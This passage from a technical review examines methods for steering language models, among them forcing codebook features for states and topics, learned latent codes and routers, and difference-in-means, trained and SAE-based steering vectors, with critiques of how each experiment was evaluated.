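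After training, Abdullah X sorted the hidden states into four clusters, matched each cluster to a state of the machine and calculated its average. Replacing the model's hidden state at one token with the average for a chosen state should then make the model predict that state's symbols. The gap between the model's prediction and the exact target, measured by KL divergence, changed as follows:

| Version | No replacement | Chosen state | Wrong state |
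|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |

The chosen state's average closes about half the gap or a little more, and a wrong state's average closes none of it. This is weaker than the near-complete shift on TokFSM, but the two results are hard to compare because they use different measures and different machines. Also, when a model can't determine the current state, its hidden states reflect several possible states, and their average can't reproduce the prediction for a state known with certainty. The experiment does show that an operator can force states selectively without codebook training.

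It also gives a reason not to rely on the 97.1% precision of the state codes. In the easy version, clusters from an untrained transformer revealed the machine's transition rules almost as well as clusters from a trained one. When the input makes the state obvious, even an untrained network's hidden states will track it. TokFSM makes the state even more obvious by spelling it out in digits, so the swaps are much better evidence than the precision figures.

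In the hard version, forcing the chosen state no longer had a selective effect, even though the models still predicted the symbols almost as well as possible. Those models had no codebooks, so forcing a code might work better. But in TokFSM the last few digits always reveal the state, so the experiment can't show how a state code would behave when the state is uncertain.

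## Does forcing topic codes change what a model writes about?

On TokFSM, Tamkin and colleagues knew exactly what the model should predict after a swap, but they checked only the next digit. In ordinary English, they generated whole passages while forcing codes for a topic such as dragons or football. They had no exact target for these passages, so they counted how many contained a word from a short list for the topic. Forcing the codes raised the count for all eleven topics they report, often from almost none of the passages to most of them. It is less clear how many of these passages were really about the topic, or how well they read.

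The experiments used two of the codebook models described earlier. One is the one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, and the other is the 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Both use attention codebooks and $k = 8$.

### Finding the codes for a topic

Most codes are active on only a few tokens. The code for months, for example, turns on for "August" and then off again. A topic lasts much longer than a word, so Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of a passage. They took the idea from earlier research linking different aspects of language to how quickly activations change along a text.

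Many tokens in any passage are words like "the" and "and" that appear whatever the topic. A code that is active on those words in a passage about football must be responding to the surrounding text, which reaches it through attention. One code in the children's story model responds to fire in this way. In a sentence about a fire spreading to some cans and bottles, it is active on "spread to" and on "cans and bottles and". In another story, a girl remembers always to be careful with matches, and the code is active on "always".

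The 50% rule can also select codes that are unrelated to the topic. In the children's story model, a few codes are active extremely often, and a code that is active nearly everywhere would pass the test for a passage about football. Tamkin and colleagues therefore read the text on which each candidate was active, and kept only codes that were also frequently active in other examples on the same topic. They don't say how many candidates they rejected, or whether they looked for codes for some topics and found none, so an operator can't tell from these results how likely the model is to have codes for a particular topic. The larger model may often have none, because many of its codes are uninterpretable.

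*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes another way to make transformers easier to interpret, criticises Tamkin and colleagues for relying mainly on qualitative assessments of interpretability. This criticism is fair for the topic codes, whose labels depend on a person's interpretation, but less fair for some simpler codes. For features such as years that begin with 2, Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns and checked the codes against them. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best single neurons, although the researchers had picked codes that already looked easy to interpret.

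### One code or all eight

To steer the model, the operator gives it a prompt, such as "The war was fought", and forces the topic codes at every token of the prompt and at each new token the model generates. Tamkin and colleagues tried two versions of this method.

The one-code version is the swap described earlier, which removes only a head's least similar code. The name is slightly misleading, because a topic usually has several codes and the operator forces all of them. When a head has several topic codes, they replace the same number of its least similar codes. For example, the Wikipedia model has 18 codes for video games, in only four of its 384 attention heads. Those four heads together select 32 codes at each token, so the "one-code" version replaces 18 of the 32.

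The all-codes version replaces everything that each of these heads selected with eight copies of one topic code, picked at random. For video games, it forces four different codes, with eight copies of each. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they get when the model runs normally, although the other 380 heads still select their own codes.

### How often the topic appeared

The table shows the share of passages that contained at least one word from the topic's list. Tamkin and colleagues report the all-codes version only for the Wikipedia model.

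| Model | Topic | Topic codes | No forcing | One-code version | All-codes version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Video game | 18, in 4 heads | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Wikipedia | Football | 18, in 8 heads | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Wikipedia | Movie | 12, in 5 heads | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | Song | 17, in 11 heads | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Children's stories | Dragon | 8 | 2.5% | 65% | – |
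| Children's stories | Slide | 12 | 2.5% | 95% | – |
| Children's stories | Friend | 9 | 42.5% | 75% | – |
| Children's stories | Flower | 8 | 0% | 90% | – |
| Children's stories | Fire | 16 | 2.5% | 100% | – |
| Children's stories | Baby | 15 | 0% | 90% | – |
| Children's stories | Princess | 14 | 40% | 87.5% | – |

Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many passages each condition had, but every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40. If so, football words appeared in 3 passages without forcing, 19 with the one-code version and 38 with the all-codes version, and those differences are too large to be due to chance.

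Forcing one code gave much weaker results for movies and songs. The number of passages with movie words rose from 11 to 17, and the number with song words rose from 8 to 13. If forcing the code had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 25% of the time for movies and 30% for songs. For these two topics, only forcing all the codes gave clear evidence of an effect.

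The final percentages are also a poor way to compare topics, because some words are common even without steering. With the codes forced, 75% of stories matched the friend list and 65% matched the dragon list, but 17 of the 40 unsteered stories already matched the friend list. Forcing the codes added 13 matching stories for friends and 25 for dragons.

### Wars that turn into video games

The effect is easiest to see when the same prompt leads to different topics. Given "The war was fought" and no steering, the Wikipedia model continues with the First World War, starting in 1914 between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. When the operator forces the video game codes, the war turns out to be a game that critics praised. With the football codes, the same opening leads within a sentence or so to an American football team in 1946. (The facts are unreliable, but so are the facts in the model's unsteered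 text.)

In the children's stories, the topic often appears later, as the dragon did in the earlier example. In one story steered towards babies, a girl named Lily loves going to the gym with her mother. A baby first appears in the third sentence, when the mother asks Lily to help put it in its crib.

The delay probably occurs because forcing a code makes some words more probable without overriding everything else the model has computed. As a made-up example, suppose that forcing the dragon codes multiplies the odds of the word "dragon" by 100 at every token. After "a little girl named", the odds might rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the model still writes "Lily". After "she saw a big, scary", they might rise from 1 in 100 to even, and half the stories mention a dragon there. A steering vector added at every token should work in much the same way, so the delay, though welcome,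 is no reason to prefer forced codes.

Other stories read less well. In one steered towards slides, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, thinks hard about how to use the slide, then asks its mom for help. Tamkin and colleagues call the steered stories "often incoherent", although they say the topics mostly come up in grammatical ways. Some of the incoherence probably comes from the model's small size. The one unsteered story printed beside them, about a trip to buy apples, makes more sense, but a single story isn't enough to show how much forcing the codes reduced coherence.

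### What a word list can miss

The cake story counts as a success because it contains the word "slide". The measure can detect that a text mentions a topic, and much of the dispute over these results would be about whether a mention is enough. Tamkin and colleagues write in their summary for FAR AI that activating the code for dragons makes the network generate text about dragons most of the time. Specifically, forcing eight codes put the word "dragon" in 65% of the stories.

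Some of the lists are also too broad. The list for video games is the single word "game", so a passage about a baseball game or the Olympic Games would count as being about video games. The list for football includes "player", "league" and "trophy", which fit many sports. Codes that pushed the model towards sport in general could score well on both topics. Tamkin and colleagues could have tested for this by counting every topic's words in every set of passages, but they report only the count for the topic they were steering towards.

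The search also presumably counts matches inside longer words. The list for princesses is "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle". It leaves out "princess", presumably because the search finds "prince" inside it. But the search would then also find "king" inside "looking" and "asking", which are common in children's stories. Similarly, "media", on the list for movies, is part of "immediately". This may be one reason why princess and movie words were so frequent without steering. The problem matters much less for dragons or flowers, because few unrelated words contain "dragon" or "flower".

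Word lists can also miss passages that are about the topic. A review of a console game that never uses the word "game" would count as a failure. The problem is worse for abstract topics, as Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Model Directions, Not Words* with a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being taken from Africa to America. They compared two topic-finding programs, one working from words and the other from SAE features. Both identified the poem's religious theme, but only the one using SAE features identified its historical and racial context. All eleven topics in the codebook experiments have an obvious keyword, so the results give little evidence about steering towards something like racial injustice or nostalgia.

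The most serious weakness is that a word list can reward text that has broken down. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used steering vectors to change which topic a model emphasised when it summarised an article. At very high strengths, steering made their models repeat sequences of words closely associated with the steering direction. A passage that just repeated "game" would score full marks on the video game list. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by separately measuring text quality, including each summary's repetitiveness and its similarity to a reference summary. Even a crude check would help. For example, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which also steers towards topics, counts an attempt as successful only if the target word appears and the output does not collapse into stuttering.

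Tamkin and colleagues report no score for fluency or relevance. Their printed examples show that the one-code version can produce readable sentences about the topic. But the number of codes listed beside each example matches the one-code version, so the paper apparently shows no text from the all-codes version. The all-codes version achieved the highest rates on Wikipedia text but is also the most likely to damage the output. Readers therefore can't tell from the printed results whether the 95% for football consists of plausible articles about football or strings of football words.

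### A real effect with nothing to compare it to

The measure is crude, but the experiment gives good evidence that the topic codes affect what the model writes. Tamkin and colleagues chose the codes by looking at the text on which they were active, before generating anything with them. Forcing them raised the share of stories containing the word "flower" from zero to 90%. It would have made little difference if the codes merely accompanied a topic without influencing the output. A general disturbance of the network is very unlikely to have caused this increase, and it would not explain why one set of codes turns a war into a video game while another turns it into football.

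The Wikipedia results also show that forcing codes in a small part of the network can be enough to change what it writes about. The video game codes occupy about 1% of the attention heads, and forcing them put "game" in more than half of the passages. But on TokFSM, the operator had to force state codes in several layers together. The results differ because moving to a particular state means replacing the old one wherever the network stores it, while mentioning a topic once in a long passage needs only a moderate, sustained push. It's hard to say how moderate, since Tamkin and colleagues don't report how long the passages were, and a longer passage gives the model more chances to use a word from the list.

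Tamkin and colleagues didn't test adding a steering vector or asking for the topic in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether forcing codes works better than either. The 65% rate for dragons is hard to judge without knowing what rate a well-chosen vector would reach with equally readable stories. A fair comparison of codes and vectors would use the same prompts and word lists for both, measure text quality, and try several values of $\alpha$ for the vector.

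Such a test should also measure the operator's effort. Forcing codes doesn't require a search for a magnitude, but Tamkin and colleagues had to find 18 codes for video games and check by hand what each one responded to. A computer can calculate a steering vector without this manual check, but the operator then has to search for a good $\alpha$. Which method takes longer probably depends on the topic and how many codes the operator has to read through.

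All of these experiments are about topics, which suit the method well because a single word is often enough to count as success. Tamkin and colleagues left sentiment, style and logical flow to future work in their 2023 preprint. In the abstract of the version published at a machine learning conference in 2024, they report that they could also guide the gender of the pronouns a model used.

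## What other learned codes have been used to control text?

Tamkin and colleagues read the text on which each code was active, decided what the code meant and then forced it. In most other work with learned codes, a trained network selects the codes, so nobody has to know what they mean. That work shows that a few dozen codes can greatly change a model's output, but it is weaker evidence that a person could use those codes to get a chosen result.

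### Codes for part of a story and for single words

*DISCODVT* (Ji and Huang, 2021) uses codes to help a model write long, coherent stories. During training, an encoder reduces a whole story to a sequence of codes, and a generator learns to rebuild the story from the codes and the prompt. The model has 256 different codes, and each code in a sequence guides about eight tokens. Ji and Huang also trained the codes to predict words that link parts of a text, such as "because".

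A new story has no text to encode, so another trained network produces the sequence of codes from the prompt. Human raters compared DiscoDVT's stories for 100 prompts with those from BART, the model that Ji and Huang started from, and judged DiscoDVT's story more coherent in 53% of cases and less coherent in 35%. Some codes have a recognisable function. Code 216, for example, often goes with openings like "The story is about". An operator might be able to force that code to start a plot summary, but in these experiments the network selects all the codes.

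Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, built T5VQVAE, a model that replaces each token of a sentence with the nearest of 10,000 codes and then reconstructs the sentence from those codes. They edited the codes for "an animal requires warmth in cold environments" by hand, one position at a time. Replacing the second code gave "an organism requires warmth", and replacing the third gave "an animal needs warmth". Sometimes an edit also changed other words. One new code for "in" produced "during" but also turned "environments" into "temperatures".

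Zhang and colleagues also changed one sentence into another in small steps. They divided the direct distance in meaning between the two sentences by the total distance covered across the steps, so a path with no detours scores 1. Over 100 pairs of sentences, T5VQVAE averaged 0.65, while Optimus, an earlier model that compresses the whole sentence into one continuous vector, averaged 0.22. T5VQVAE's smoother paths could come from its discrete codes, but having a separate code for every token could also explain them alone.

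Editing these codes is close to editing words. For example, the word "not" has two codes, and "animal" has three or four, depending on its role in the sentence. The results of edits were harder to predict when the model had to reason. Given that a human is a kind of object and a child is a kind of young human, the model should conclude that a child is a kind of object. When the researchers varied the code for "object" in the first premise, one of the model's conclusions was "a young object is a kind of child".

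### A router with 32 steering vectors

Dynamic Latent Routing, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, combines codes with steering vectors. Each of its 32 codes has a learned vector, and a small network called a router selects one code for every chunk of four tokens. At one layer, the model adds the selected vector to the hidden state of each token in the chunk:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, e_{a_{m(t)}}, \qquad m(t) = \lfloor (t-1)/4 \rfloor$$

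Here $m(t)$ is the number of the chunk that contains token $t$, $a_m$ is the code selected for chunk $m$, and $e_{a_m}$ is that code's vector. Tokens 1 to 4 form chunk 0 and tokens 5 to 8 form chunk 1. The scale $\alpha$ is constant, so the router selects which vector to add but not how strongly to add it.

The router is a single matrix that multiplies the hidden state of the chunk's first token to give each code a score. Selecting one of 32 codes takes only 5 bits per chunk, far less than the codebooks in a codebook model transmit. But those codebooks have to pass on everything the rest of the network needs from a component, while here the code is only added to the original hidden state.

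Some earlier methods add codes to the text as extra tokens, which the model must learn to handle during finetuning. Yu and colleagues tested one of these methods, TokenAssorted, with the same small amount of training. On a set of school maths problems, their smallest model scored 15.7% with TokenAssorted, compared with 46.0% with ordinary finetuning.

### Search, select, update

Nobody tells the model which codes to use for a training example. It finds out by trying some, in three steps.

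- **Search:** the router samples several sequences of codes for the same training text. (The paper gives the number as eight in one place and four in another.)
- **Select:** the model calculates how probable the text is with each sequence and keeps the best one.
- **Update:** training adjusts the selected codes' vectors, the router and the language model itself.

Suppose a training text has eight tokens and therefore two chunks. The router samples the sequences (5, 12), (5, 30) and (7, 12), which give the text log-probabilities of −14, −11 and −13. The second sequence is chosen because it gives the text the highest probability, about 20 times that given by the first ($e^3 \approx 20$). Training then changes vectors 5 and 30 to make the text even more probable, and makes the router more likely to select 5 and then 30 in a similar context.

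The loss for a text $x$ and its selected codes $a$ has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x) \;-\; \log\frac{p(x \mid a)}{\mathrm{sg}(p(x))} \;-\; \alpha_{\text{policy}} \log p(a \mid x) \;+\; \alpha_{\text{reg}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first part trains the model to predict the text without any codes. The second rewards codes for making the text more probable than without them. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant, so in practice these two parts train the model on the same text twice, once without codes and once with them. The third part trains the router to select the winning codes. The last part encourages codes to be distributed like words in a language, with a few common codes, many rarer ones and little immediate repetition. Without it, the router sends almost everything to a single code.

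Yu and colleagues base the idea on their proof that, in certain decision problems whose rewards change over time, searching over sequences of short plans finds the best way to reach a goal. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover their language models, because the reward in those models is the model's own probability for the text, which changes as the model trains.

When the model answers a new question, it has no known answer to score candidate codes against, so it relies on what the router has learned.

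### How much the codes add

Yu and colleagues finetuned six open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Dynamic Latent Routing did better than ordinary finetuning in all 24 combinations, by 6.6 percentage points on average. They also trained a version with only one code ($C = 1$), which adds the same learned vector to every token. The table averages their results over the six models:

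| Questions | Ordinary finetuning | One vector | 32 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.5% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| ScienceQA (school science and other subjects) | 53.4% | 57.1% | 64.1% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 55.5% | 57.8% | 61.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.3% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Average | 59.9% | 62.3% | 66.5% |

So about 2.4 points of the gain appear with a single vector, and the other 4.2 require a choice of codes. This comes closest to testing codes against a steering vector in the same models, but it isn't the comparison an operator needs. The single vector was part of the finetuning, which also changed the rest of the model, whereas a steering vector is usually added to a model that is left unchanged. Each of the 32 codes is also a vector added at a fixed strength, so the experiment compares a vector that changes with the text to one that doesn't. It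 gives no reason to think that replacing part of the hidden state with codes would work better than adding a vector.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. All methods used the same data and number of training steps, but the search requires extra computation at each step. Yu and colleagues also tried several layers for each model and reported the best, which isn't an option in ordinary finetuning. For the smallest model on ScienceQA, layer 1 gave 55.3%, while the other layers gave between 47.2% and 50.2%, close to the 48.0% from ordinary finetuning. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, two of the layers gave only 32% and 33%, far below the 56.7% from ordinary finetuning. For the other four models, Yu and colleagues' method beat ordinary finetuning at every layer tried, so the gain doesn't come only from picking the best layer.

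The evidence that the search step matters has a similar problem. Scores fell by an average of 5.0 points when the router sampled only one sequence, so it had no alternatives to choose from. For the smallest model on ScienceQA, the reported drop is 7.7 points, from 55.3% to 47.6%. But the first figure comes from layer 1 and the second from layer 14, where the full method scored 49.2%. The drop at layer 14 is therefore 1.6 points.

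### Removing and replacing the router's codes

The codes could in principle have been a useful aid during training that the finished model no longer needed. To check, Yu and colleagues set the scale to zero in the trained models, so that the codes had no effect. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 6.2 to 17.4 points in the four Qwen models. When they replaced the router's codes with random ones, it fell by 4.8 to 11.7 points. The two Llama models extend the lower ends of these ranges to 3.4 and 2.6. Subtracting the losses from the original scores gives:

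| Model | Ordinary finetuning | Codes set to zero | Random codes | Router's codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 49.1% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.4% | 57.7% | 58.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.4% | 60.1% | 64.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Without codes, the models do about as well as ordinarily finetuned ones, which is consistent with part of the loss training them to work without codes. Turning the codes off removes most of the method's gain, but the model remains usable. Random codes do better than none in all six models, so part of the benefit, at most about a third, comes from adding any of the learned vectors, and the rest depends on which code the router selects.

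Individual codes have mixed effects. Yu and colleagues took code 0 in the smallest model and put other codes in its place wherever the router had selected it. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on biology questions and fell by 4.0 points on physics questions. Replacing code 0 in the 4-billion-parameter model raised accuracy in chemistry by 9.8 points. (The models trained separately, so the two codes numbered 0 have nothing to do with each other.)

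The examples suggest that the codes might make the models favor visible features. One biology question asks for an animal's genotype for fur length and offers "FF" or "short fur". With code 0, the smallest model picks "short fur". Without it, the model correctly picks "FF". In chemistry, the larger model calls a fizzing can of soda a chemical change with its own code 0, and correctly calls it a physical change without the code. Yu and colleagues conclude that the chemistry code makes the model judge changes by how they look. Three examples are weak evidence for this, especially since all were chosen because the model answered correctly only without the code. Yu and colleagues also picked out striking differences from many combinations of model, code and subject, and some differences would be large by chance.

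Longer sequences of codes are more closely tied to a subject than short ones. For each sequence that occurred more than 30 times, the researchers calculated what share of its occurrences came from its most common subject. The shares were higher than the 17% or so expected from random selection, and they rose with the length of the sequence. Forcing one code throughout might therefore be the wrong way to change the subject of a text.

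But none of these experiments tests whether a code can change the topic. The question fixes what the answer is about, and Yu and colleagues count how many answers are correct. A code that improves biology scores might not make a model more likely to mention biology in a story. The evidence on topic codes, by contrast, covers what the text mentioned but not how good it was.

### Correcting sums by swapping codes

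In one experiment, Yu and colleagues selected codes by hand in a small transformer that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers. The model has 30 codes and uses one for each digit of the answer.

Arithmetic makes a good test because the steps are known. In 959,271 + 040,756 = 1,000,027, the tens column produces a carry. The next four columns each add up to 9, so each passes on a carry only if it receives one, and the model has to track the carry through all four. The model learned codes that match these chains of carries without explicit training on carries. For example, 93% of the uses of code 21 are in such chains. The codes therefore resemble the state codes on TokFSM.

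The model gets 95.5% of its test problems right, compared with 73% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. It gets 12.3% right with random codes and 0.1% with no codes, so unlike the question-answering models, it can't do the task without its codes.

For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the code at each of five positions with each of the 29 others. At three of the positions, at least one replacement corrected the answer in 27% to 31% of cases. At the other two, this happened in 8% and 2% of cases. The model was wrong on about 117 of 2,600 problems, so replacing the code at any one of the three better positions could correct roughly 32 to 36 errors.

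This shows that changing a single code can change an answer, but it is far from a method for correcting the model. The researchers had to know the right answer to recognise a successful swap. They also had 29 attempts at each position, and a digit has only ten possible values, so some attempts might succeed by luck. An operator who doesn't know the answer would need a rule that works across problems. The best rule they found, replacing code 16 with code 25 at one position, corrected 10 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 5 in 2,600, or 0.2 percentage points.

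They report a more impressive 93.5% for transplanting codes across operations, presumably between addition and subtraction, against 75.5% for random codes, but they don't describe the procedure. Using random codes throughout an answer left only 12.3% of answers right, so the transplant test must have replaced fewer codes or measured something else.

A better test of control would be to try to produce a chosen wrong answer. An operator could force a code for "a carry arrives here" where there is no carry, and check whether the digit goes up by exactly one. A result from Yu and colleagues suggests this might work. When they shuffled the codes among the positions in problems with long chains of carries, the misplaced codes tended to cause errors of a single carry, while random codes caused less orderly errors.

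### Letting a reward select the codes

The router learns from example texts. Reinforcement learning can instead train a network to select codes that lead to highly rated answers. A reward function scores the model's answers, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Each choice is usually the next token, so Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, has about 152,000 options at every step and about 23 billion possible combinations over two steps.

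*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, January 2026) reduces the choice at each step to 128 codes, called latent actions, so two steps allow only 16,384 combinations. It builds on work by Jia and colleagues (2025), who had already used latent actions for reinforcement learning, and follows their method for learning the codes.

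First, one network takes the text up to and including the next token and selects a code. A language model then predicts that token from the earlier text and the code. A choice among 128 codes carries 7 bits, while identifying one of 152,000 tokens takes about 17, so the code can narrow down the next token but not fully identify it. During a real conversation the next token doesn't exist yet, so a second network, the policy, learns to predict the same codes from the earlier text alone. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy while the language model stays frozen. At each step the policy selects a code, and the language model uses it to generate the next token.

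Li and colleagues were also short of text paired with images, so they trained another network to take the internal representation of plain text and estimate what it would be with a matching picture. This let them learn the codes from ordinary text as well.

They tested the method on role-playing and on personalised conversations about images, with answers of around 200 tokens. Another language model scored each answer against a reference answer. Selecting codes did 4% better than ordinary reinforcement learning on tokens, averaged over all settings.

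People control such a system through the reward. To keep a chatbot in character, for example, they reward answers that stay in character, and the policy learns which codes help. Nobody has to work out what each code means, but a new goal requires another round of training. An operator could try to override the policy and force a code by hand, but this probably wouldn't do much to control the topic, because each code was trained to help with only the next token. As with a codebook model, the operator would also need a language model already trained to use the codes, even though the language model stays frozen during the last stage of training.

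### Codes that decide where to add a vector

Codes can also help with steering without entering the language model. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used them to choose which attention heads of an ordinary, frozen model should receive a steering vector, mainly to make the model's answers more truthful.

For each head, they trained a separate small network, a quantized autoencoder, on the head's activations at the end of true and false answers. It compresses the activation, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 codes. Training pushes the codes for true answers away from those for false ones. Two further small networks then learn which sequences of codes are typical of each kind. A new answer gets a high score if its codes look more like those of true answers:

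$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{true}}(x) - \log p_{\text{false}}(x)$$

The final rating of a head is the probability that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one. A head with a rating of 0.5 is useless for telling them apart, and one with a rating of 1 separates them perfectly. Zhan and colleagues picked the 48 best heads and added a vector to each, which was the head's average activation for true answers minus its average for false ones. They steered better-rated heads more strongly.

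They compared this with an earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds the same kind of vector but picks the heads with linear classifiers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, REAL scored 20% higher than ITI on average in relative terms, and 81.5% higher at most. Most of that largest gap arose because ITI made one model worse. The model picked the right answer to 40.2% of the questions without steering, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with REAL. Across seven models, REAL scored between 3.3 and 12.4 points higher than no steering.

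The choice of heads matters. One Llama 2 model scored 28.5% without steering and 40.7% when REAL added vectors to 30 heads. Adding vectors at equal strength to all 1,024 heads lowered the score to 17.8%. The video game codes in the Wikipedia codebook model were also in only a few heads, but the operator found those heads by looking for the codes. With an ordinary model, the operator has to work out where to intervene as well as what to add.

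It is less clear that the codes themselves explain the result. The autoencoder can detect patterns that a linear classifier misses, but a continuous network of similar size might do the same. The codes are used only before steering begins. No person or router selects one while the model writes, and the method adds an ordinary steering vector to the hidden state.

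## How are steering vectors made, and how well do they work?

The vectors that REAL added to attention heads were differences between two averages, the most common kind of steering vector. Researchers can also train a vector directly or take one from a sparse autoencoder. They add all of these to the hidden state in much the same way. On AxBench, the main benchmark for steering towards a concept, vectors added at the same layer of the same model have scored from 0.02 to 0.90 out of 2, depending on how they were made. Prompting scores about 1.08 on that model, and only more elaborate methods have beaten it. Forced codes have no AxBench score to compare with these.

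### From exact sentences to concepts

In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019), Subramani and his colleagues tested whether a single vector could make a language model write a given sentence. They used LSTMs, the leading design before transformers. They kept the model's weights fixed, added the vector to its hidden state at every step, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible. The largest of their three models then reproduced nearly every sentence word for word. But Subramani says the vectors could also reproduce random strings of up to 28 tokens, so they may partly have stored the text instead of relying on what the model had learned about language.

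In 2022 they moved to a small GPT-2 model, where adding the vector at one middle layer, and only at the first token, was nearly always enough. They made the sentiment vector by subtracting the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, and it changed a review of bland desserts into a review of tasty ones. Finding the vector for each review still required a separate optimisation.

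Turner, Thiergart and colleagues removed that step in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). In their method, activation addition, the operator runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other:

$$\tilde{h} = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

Making the vector takes two short runs of the model and no training, but it still requires finding a good layer and coefficient $c$. The researchers usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. They measured the effect on toxicity and sentiment, but also relied on hand-picked demonstrations. Of 12 vectors that seemed to show something distinctive, they left one out because its first few completions were unimpressive.

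### Averaging over many examples

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, so a vector from one pair of prompts carries some unrelated differences. Averaging over many texts should cancel most of these. The difference in means uses the hidden states from a set of texts that contain the concept, $H^+$, and a set that don't, $H^-$:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$$

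Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. Two tokens from texts about dragons have hidden states (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two tokens from other texts have (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the change. If the model's hidden state is (2, 1), adding $\alpha w$ with $\alpha = 5$ moves it to (5, 5).

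The same vector can also detect the concept through the dot product $h \cdot w$. The two dragon tokens score 6.4 and 9.2, and the other two score 2.2 and 3.4. The state (2, 1) scores 2.0 before steering and 7.0 after, which is within the range of the dragon tokens.

Averaging can't remove an unintended difference that consistently separates the two sets of texts. If every dragon text is a story and every other text is a news report, $w$ points partly towards stories.

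### Training the vector

Gradient descent can look for a vector that has the right effect on the output. The simplest version adds a vector $w$ to the hidden state at every token and adjusts it to make example texts $y$ about the concept more probable after their prompts $x$:

$$\max_w \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h_i \leftarrow h_i + w)$$

This is close to the 2019 method, except that one vector has to work for many texts.

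Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For each token $i$ it calculates a reading, $r_i = \max(0,\, h_i \cdot w)$. It then adds $w$ to every token, multiplied by the average of the $k$ highest readings in the text:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \bar{r}_{\text{top }k}\, w$$

If the readings are 0, 0.4, 3 and 5 and $k$ is 2, training adds $4w$ to all four tokens. The loss has one term that rewards predicting the example text and another that penalises readings outside the top $k$, here the 0.4, so that the direction tends to respond to only a few tokens. After training, the operator picks $\alpha$ and adds $\alpha w$, as with a difference in means.

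### Taking the vector from an SAE

Both of these approaches start from a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It learns thousands of features without labels, and somebody names them later, much as Tamkin and colleagues named codes. The SAE's encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into feature strengths $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds a direction $d_j$ for each feature and approximately rebuilds the hidden state as

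$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant. The simplest way to steer with feature $f$ is to add $\alpha d_f$ to the hidden state and ignore the rest of the SAE.

Clamping fixes the feature's strength instead. The operator records what the SAE failed to rebuild, $e = h - \hat{h}$, sets $z_f$ to $\alpha$, runs the decoder, and adds $e$ back. Everything cancels except the one feature:

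$$\tilde{h} = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

If the operator clamps a feature at 100, this adds $100\,d_f$ at a token where the feature was off, but only $70\,d_f$ where it was already at 30. The change therefore depends on the input, as it does when forcing a code. But forcing a code removes the code it replaces, while clamping leaves the other features unchanged and lets the operator choose any strength.

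### How AxBench scores a text

AxBench compares these methods with prompting and finetuning on 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written labels for SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 example responses that included it, and 72 responses from the unsteered Gemma model served as examples without it. Each set of 144 cost less than a cent.

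This design may have put the difference-in-means method at a disadvantage. If one model writes all the positive examples and another writes all the negative ones, the average difference between the two sets includes the difference in the models' writing styles.

To test a vector, Wu and colleagues steered the model while it answered ten ordinary requests that usually had nothing to do with the concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for each concept on five of the requests, and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it related to the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

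$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{request}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

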